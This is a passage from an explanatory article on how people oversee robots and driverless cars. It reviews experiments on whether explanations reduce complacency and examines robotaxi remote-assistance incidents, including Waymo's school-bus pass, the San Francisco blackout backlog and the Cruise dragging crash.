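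The agent was also wrong in 37.5% of missions, so participants had good reason to check it. A household robot might be wrong once a month. Bainbridge warned that people cannot monitor something for long if it rarely changes, and this applies much more to that robot than to this agent.

### When one more detail made people careless

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues looked for complacency, the tendency to go along with an automated system without checking it. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. According to Bhaskara, they also had to answer messages from their commanders and watch for threats, so they could not give the agent all their attention.

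One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third group saw the reason and how long ago the report had come in. Participants who saw the reason but not the age of the report accepted the fewest bad suggestions. Those who saw both accepted more, and did not differ significantly from those who saw no reason. The groups did not differ in how often they wrongly rejected good suggestions.

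The extra detail was true but ambiguous. When a report of fog was an hour old, participants could not tell from the message whether the fog was still there or had cleared. Wright and colleagues conclude that this ambiguity encouraged complacency.

The message that gave only the reason worked best, but participants rated the system as less usable with it than with either of the other messages. Trust was also lowest in the reason-only group and highest in the group given the ambiguous detail, although the overall difference in trust was not significant. A company that chose between these messages by asking its customers might well have rejected the most effective one.

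In the first experiment, participants knew only about events on their current route. In a second, they also received information about the suggested alternative. RoboLeader's reasons now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The reasons may have helped in the first experiment mainly because they supplied facts about the surroundings that participants could not get elsewhere. If so, a camera view of the kitchen floor might help the owner of a household robot as much as an explanation would.

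Two other studies in Bhaskara's review also found limits to adding information. In one, Selkowitz and colleagues had people monitor a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers, and paused the simulation to ask the participants questions. Participants gave the best answers about the robot's reasoning and what would happen next when the display included predicted outcomes. When the display also showed uncertainty, they did not score significantly better than with any of the simpler displays. The extra information may have overwhelmed them, as Bhaskara suggests, but they did not score significantly worse with the fullest display than with the others.

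In the other study, people planned routes for soldiers and a robot. They used the least fuel when they saw the reasons behind the suggested routes, more when they also saw predictions, and the most when they saw neither. The amount of information made no difference to battery use, but participants who saw reasons, with or without predictions, spent longer at each checkpoint. Added information can therefore slow people down, although Mercado and colleagues found no such effect.

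### Faster novices and slower experts

People who can predict a robot better might also work with it better. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested both prediction and teamwork with a software-controlled helper in the video game Minecraft. The helper collected materials and made items for an 89-piece house, but only the person could build it.

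The researchers wrote the helper's policy by hand as small decision trees, each with two layers of questions leading to one of four outcomes. They could therefore show participants the exact policy, so if the explanation didn't help, inaccuracy could not be the cause.

In the first study, 48 people watched about 10 minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase stating the helper's current decision, and the whole decision tree with the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes, the software blanked the game and gave them questions to answer.

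- The explanations made no difference to how well people knew what was currently happening, probably because they could already see the game through the helper's eyes.
- Both explanations improved their answers about how the helper made decisions.
- Only the tree improved their predictions of its behaviour.

Prediction improved modestly. The published test statistic implies that the type of explanation accounted for about 8% of the variation in prediction scores, excluding differences between individuals.

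The second study tested whether this knowledge was useful. Thirty people, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, built the house alone and then with the helper under the same three conditions. Their solo times fell into two clusters, and the researchers called the 13 slower builders novices and the 17 faster ones experts.

Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not speed them up. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the helper's guess about what they were doing than when it showed only the helper's own policy. Paleja and colleagues suspect that experts could already anticipate a cooperative helper, so looking at the display took more time than it saved.

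The decision tree, the only explanation that had improved people's predictions in the first study, did not make novices or experts faster in the second. Both groups still rated the helper with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the helper with no explanation, so an expert could finish later with the explanation and still think more highly of the helper.

The split between novices and experts came from the data rather than the original design, and the groups were small. The experts' slowdown was barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). The researchers also tuned the helper to be highly cooperative and planted no faults in it, so the study measures the time lost to explanations only when nothing goes wrong. If the helper had sometimes started using the wrong materials, an expert looking at the tree might have saved far more time than they spent reading it.

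### What trust can and cannot reveal

Researchers often measure whether an explanation restores trust after a failure. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, participants followed a robot or virtual human partner that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the hazard or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the failure as a detection error repaired participants' belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a deliberate choice repaired only their belief in its ability.

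People regain faith in a guide's ability because it admits it cannot detect a hazard. This is odd from a supervisor's point of view, since the guide may miss the next hazard too unless something has changed. The result also gives companies an awkward incentive to lie when a robot took a risk on purpose, because falsely saying that it could not detect the hazard would best restore its reputation.

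In another experiment, Bensch and Eriksson (2023, *Mining multi-modal communication patterns in interaction with explainable and non-explainable robots*) had 20 people instruct Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, to move pieces in a board game. In one version, the robot explained why it could not follow an instruction, for example because a cell was out of reach. In the other, it often did nothing. Overall, the researchers found no difference between the versions in how people responded through speech and gesture. They found differences between men and women, but only by searching the data for patterns afterwards, and with so few people, these differences would need to be tested in another study.

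Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) measured trust much more thoroughly in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, an experiment with Pepper, although they did not test explanations. They studied what happens when a robot makes mistakes and whether its expressiveness matters. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the participants were 50 healthy adult men. Half met a Pepper that gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and the other half met one that said the same words but stayed still. A hidden person controlled both versions from a script.

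Each participant had two error-free conversations with the robot, then a third in which it interrupted, wandered off the subject and defended its views illogically. In each conversation, the participant chose a survival item for a desert island and ranked five paintings. The robot then argued for a different item and criticised the ranking, and the researchers recorded whether participants changed their minds.

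Once the robot began making errors, its influence on decisions fell by more than half, and trust ratings dropped for both versions. It is less clear how much expressiveness added to the damage. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and further. But *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, the researchers' own article (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), describes errors as damaging trust and influence with or without expressiveness, and stresses the difference in brain activity. In exploratory analyses of the expressive robot's errors, men with higher levels of the hormone oxytocin trusted the robot less and followed its advice less often.

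The men's response looks like healthy scepticism, since they were right to give less weight to illogical advice. The study does not measure calibrated reliance, however, because nobody can be right or wrong about which painting they prefer. It also cannot show whether participants would have kept accepting good advice from a robot that was only sometimes wrong. For most participants the errors came last in a session of about two and a half hours, so tiredness may have contributed, though Topoglu and colleagues report small supporting effects when they varied the order.

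### Do explanations make people rely on a robot too much?

A common objection to explanations is that they give people a reason to stop checking, and some evidence supports it. People accepted more of RoboLeader's bad advice when it added ambiguous detail to its reason than when it gave the reason alone. Participants in the Minecraft study thought more highly of the helper when it showed its decision tree, whether or not they worked faster.

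The objection is too broad, though. Reasons led people to reject more bad plans in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, and to accept fewer bad ones in the first RoboLeader experiment. In both cases, people could weigh the reasons against other information. When they can't, a false reason may be just as persuasive as a true one.

A direct test would deliberately give people some false explanations. Suppose a robot proposes 20 good plans and 20 bad ones. It gives its true reason for half of each group, and for the rest it gives a convincing reason that played no part in its choice. If people accept more of the bad plans when the reason is false, the false explanations are doing harm, and the difference measures how much. None of the experiments above included this comparison.

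Designers have proposed several remedies for overreliance. One that researchers have tested repeatedly is showing uncertainty. It produced the 14-point improvement in rejecting bad plans, but no measurable gain for the people monitoring the squad robot. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), Stowers and colleagues found that operators performed better when the display showed uncertainty but seemed to find it less usable. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further.

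The wording may explain some of these differences. An operator who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" knows what to check. A half-transparent block on a chart shows only that something is in doubt, and the operator still has to work out what to do about it. Acceptance of good plans held steady in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, although a general warning could make people reject more of everything.

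Another remedy is to explain only surprising actions, as the algorithm by Wang, Calandra and Klös is meant to do. People would have less to read, and the Minecraft experts did work faster with less on the display. But nobody in that experiment saw explanations of surprises alone, and the algorithm has not been tested with users. Explaining only surprises also creates a new way to rely on the robot too much. Chen and colleagues cite a distinction between compliance, which means acting when a system raises an alert, and reliance, which means taking no precautions when it doesn't. An owner who gets used to hearing about every surprise may take silence to mean that all is well, even though the algorithm can miss mistakes that follow a familiar routine.

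None of these experiments tested training people on a robot's failures, so of the possible remedies it has the least support from them. Ordinary experience does not seem to be enough, since flying more hours did not help airline pilots explain their autopilots. The Pepper study shows that seeing failures can change behaviour, but a supervisor needs to become more selective rather than more suspicious in general.

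With the simplest display in Mercado and colleagues' study, participants accepted 76% of good plans and rejected 55% of bad ones. If training made them reject both kinds of plan 20 percentage points more often, they would accept 56% of good plans and reject 75% of bad ones. Over eight missions, they would make about 5.1 correct decisions instead of 5.5. The training would therefore make them worse supervisors overall, unless the bad plans were much more harmful than the good ones were useful. To be worthwhile, the training would have to teach them to recognise the situations in which the robot fails, such as strong sunlight on a pale floor.

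### Stopping a robot in time

In the experiments that come closest to measuring oversight, the software proposed something and a person approved or rejected it. The best results therefore apply to a robot that states its plan, gives its reasons and waits for approval. Most robots in this field act without waiting, so the person has to notice the problem while it is happening.

Reading an explanation leaves less time to stop the robot. Suppose the household robot is sliding a mug towards the edge of the counter and will push it off in five seconds. The owner takes one second to notice, two to read the robot's explanation and one to say "stop". The robot then takes 1.7 seconds to react, the average for the physical-assistance robot BRIDGE. The total is 5.7 seconds, so the mug falls. Without reading the explanation, the owner could have stopped the robot in 3.7 seconds.

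The explanation could still have helped if it had come earlier. An owner who knew that the robot often misjudges the edge of the counter might have been watching and noticed the mistake half a second sooner. CW-Net's low reading for the cyclist similarly made a safety driver more alert, but this involved only one driver, on a private track.

An experiment on timely intervention would have to let the robot begin its mistake unexpectedly, after behaving well for long enough that the supervisor's attention could drift. Researchers would then record when the person noticed, whether they chose the right correction, and whether it took effect in time to prevent harm. They would also need runs without a fault, to count how often people stopped a robot that was working properly. Comparing explanations given beforehand, during the mistake and not at all would show whether the information helps supervisors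 enough to justify the time and attention it takes to read.

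## What happens when a whole fleet asks people for help?

A person who supervises one robot can watch it continuously. Robotaxi companies, the main large-scale users of remote assistance, run hundreds or thousands of driverless cars with far fewer remote staff. These staff, often called agents, answer a question from one car and then take the next from another.

Alphabet's Waymo has described its system in the most detail. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies about their remote staff. Their published replies, which include Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, and a ten-page letter from Waymo, explain much of how the work is organised. Most of this information is the companies' own account, which outsiders cannot check.

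### One question from a car

Suppose a car reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and could be closing either of two lanes. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and Waymo's letter, the exchange then works roughly as follows:

1. The car asks which lane the cones close. It may ask even when it could confidently go ahead, as an extra check.
2. Software passes the question to a free agent who has a certificate for that type of request.
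3. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question. For harder problems, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it to consider.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent goes back to the pool and waits for a request from any other car.

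An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car keeps driving or waiting under its own control in the meantime. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies, for instance because an obstacle has moved.

Agents can also suggest things a car would not normally do. On a narrow street blocked by a truck, one agent guided a car into a private driveway to make room, although Waymo's cars usually stay out of driveways. In another Waymo example, the car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

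### Advice and remote driving

The car keeps the driving decision partly because of delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. If a steering command took as long to get back, the car would travel 6.7 metres before responding, plus the distance it covered while the person reacted. A remote driver would have to steer and brake despite that delay, but an agent who only has to identify a closed lane can take several seconds, because the car's own software still brakes for a pedestrian.

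Under this arrangement, the vehicle also has a fallback when nobody answers. Aurora requires that its driverless trucks stay safe without a reply, so a truck that gets none might pull off the freeway. Motional's cars stop in a safe position if they lose the connection.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely, as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, they can do this only after the car has stopped, and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a much narrower tool for a car stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road, which lets a specially trained agent prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo reported in February 2026 that nobody had used this tool outside training.

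The distinction between advising and driving matters less if the car usually does what the person suggests. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, accepts that Waymo does not fully operate its cars remotely but considers this beside the point, because a car that has to "phone a friend" is not really in autonomous mode. A school-bus incident in Texas shows how much a single word from a remote helper can matter.

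### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed illegally, but there was no crash.

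The companies all told Markey that their cars reject dangerous advice. This safeguard should work when an agent draws a path through a cyclist, because the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. It is much weaker when the agent supplies a fact. The car had asked about the signals because it needed help judging them, so it had little to check the answer against. Waymo could have programmed the car to stay put and ask a second person if its own estimate still favoured active signals.

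*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated pictures. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The bus was standing still, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have looked much the same. The agent may have misread the scene, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

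Austin's school district has recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars near school buses. Most published accounts of them discuss the driving software and do not mention an agent. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles for a software update in December 2025. On November 9, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

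### The San Francisco power cut

A wrong answer affects one car, but on Saturday, December 20, 2025, many cars in San Francisco waited too long for answers at the same time. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark across it. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

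Waymo's cars had instructions to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which means stopping, letting earlier arrivals go first and then crossing. But a car would occasionally ask a human agent to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time its cars met thousands of dark lights within hours. They crossed more than 7,000 successfully, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed.

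Some cars therefore stood and waited, which added to the congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars in the right order. An agent who answers one car at a time, without a view of the whole street, can't easily work out that order.

Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the area and told the cars to pull over so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company still had not released the number of cars that got stuck. By a city hearing on March 2, officials had data from Waymo showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.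 SFCTA, the county transportation authority, instead refers to more than 1,500 stalled cars. One car can stall several times, so there may have been fewer stalled cars than stops.

People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and San Francisco's first responders moved at least two themselves. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. City staff also had to wait to reach Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders.

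Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. In its account, Waymo does not say how many confirmation requests the cars sent, how long they waited for replies, or how many of the stops were due to ordinary traffic.

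### Why staffing for an average day fails

Some invented numbers show how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each asks one question every two hours that takes an agent 30 seconds to answer. The number of people needed is

cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

On an ordinary day, 1,000 cars that each ask 0.5 questions an hour, at 30 seconds per question, need about 4.2 people's continuous attention (1,000 × 0.5 × 30 ÷ 3,600). If the power fails and each car asks ten questions an hour, they need about 83 people (1,000 × 10 × 30 ÷ 3,600).

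A sensible manager would schedule more than 4.2 people, because some minutes are busier than others. Ten would seem generous. If each car's questions were independent of the others', more than ten cars would need attention at once less than 1% of the time. A badly parked truck in one district is unrelated to misplaced cones in another, so a rush of questions in one place usually coincides with a quiet spell elsewhere.

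A power cut removes this protection because it gives the cars the same reason to ask at the same time. Ten agents can answer 1,200 questions an hour, while 1,000 moving cars would ask 10,000. If a waiting car stands still and asks nothing new, the queue grows until only 120 cars are moving, because they ask as many questions as the agents can answer. The other 880 wait an average of 880 ÷ 1,200 hours, or 44 minutes. The queue would nearly reach that length within about 20 minutes. Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave 760 cars waiting.

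This example makes the problem look worse than it is for Waymo, whose cars can often settle a question themselves. But it also leaves out cars that get stuck behind those that are waiting, which understates the problem.

According to its published figures, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all 70 did nothing but answer 30-second questions, they could handle about 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 per car. The real capacity for any one type of question is lower, because agents may answer only the types they are certified to answer, and some of the 70 handle collisions and the police.

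A company could keep dozens of extra people on standby, but they would have little to do on most days. It could also have its cars ask for help less often. The statistical rules described earlier set a cut-off for each decision, but they don't account for the length of the queue. A confirmation that is worth a ten-second wait may not be worth a 40-minute wait when the car is blocking an ambulance.

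During a power outage, many cars have the same question, so one person who sends them all a map of the affected streets could do more than dozens of people answering cars separately. But mistakes could also do more harm. An agent who wrongly tells one car that a light is dead endangers one junction, whereas a wrong entry on the map could send every car in the district through working red lights as if they were four-way stops. The cars would still need to check each light themselves, and somebody would need to confirm the map before it took effect.

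### When a car acts before anyone can answer

Extra staff are no help if the car misreads what happened and acts straight away. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

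Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Moving out of traffic is often reasonable after a side impact. The car began the manoeuvre on its own, without waiting for a remote assistant to look at the scene. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars in October 2023, the month of the crash, and in November the company had recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash.

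Several companies also rely on pulling over when a car loses contact with its agents. The Cruise collision shows that this is safe only if the car can detect what is around and beneath it. A person might have recognised the danger from suitable camera pictures, but only if the car had stayed still long enough for them to look.

In January 2026, NHTSA began investigating a less serious collision, in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed it to the kerb. The child had walked away from the car and reported minor injuries. However, Waymo told Markey in its letter that although agents are alerted to confirm a collision, the car will pull over with or without their confirmation. Waiting may also be dangerous, for example when a car has crashed on a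 freeway. The choice between stopping and moving therefore still depends on how well the car has assessed the collision.

### What companies have disclosed

Markey's investigation produced the most complete comparison so far. All the figures below come from the companies.

| Company | Where the remote staff work | One-way delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
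| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |

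Senator Edward J. Markey's office is most critical of Waymo's overseas staff, who make up about half of its agents and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States. The licences are a reasonable concern, because an agent who has never driven in Texas may not know its rules on school buses. The extra tenth of a second of delay from working overseas matters much less when a reply takes several seconds anyway. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has established a limit for remote assistance. In the power cut, cars were waiting for a free agent, and a faster connection would not have shortened the wait.

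None of the seven companies would reveal how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo calls the number a trade secret and argues that it is not material to the system's performance, since the car resolves most requests on its own. It says that requests per mile have fallen but gives no figures. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions has gone up or down.

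Markey wants the number because he thinks frequent help would undermine the claim that the cars are autonomous. The number also matters for emergency planning, but a city preparing for an earthquake would need more than an average. It would need to know how many requests the cars make when the traffic lights fail, how many the staff can answer an hour, and how long the slowest replies took in the last emergency. In 2025, Waymo did hire the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its training and practices follow an industry guideline and examined whether the work counts as assistance or remote driving.

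No federal standards govern remote assistance. Markey has written to NHTSA that the industry is "in urgent need of federal oversight", and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he wants federal officials to investigate. In his report, he calls for clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand, but does not propose a maximum delay or a minimum number of staff.

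Later incidents have exposed problems that such benchmarks might not cover. After a mass shooting in Austin around the start of March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance. A police officer got in and drove it out of the way, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports. Someone standing beside the car could redirect it faster with the steering wheel than through remote assistance, though some robotaxis do not have a steering wheel.

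On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones. Three of the cars had driven into the same closure on Route 101, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo's agents respond to requests from the cars and do not continuously watch them. If a car mistakes a closed road for an open one and is confident enough not to ask for help, no agent will be looking at its cameras, no matter how many agents are on duty.
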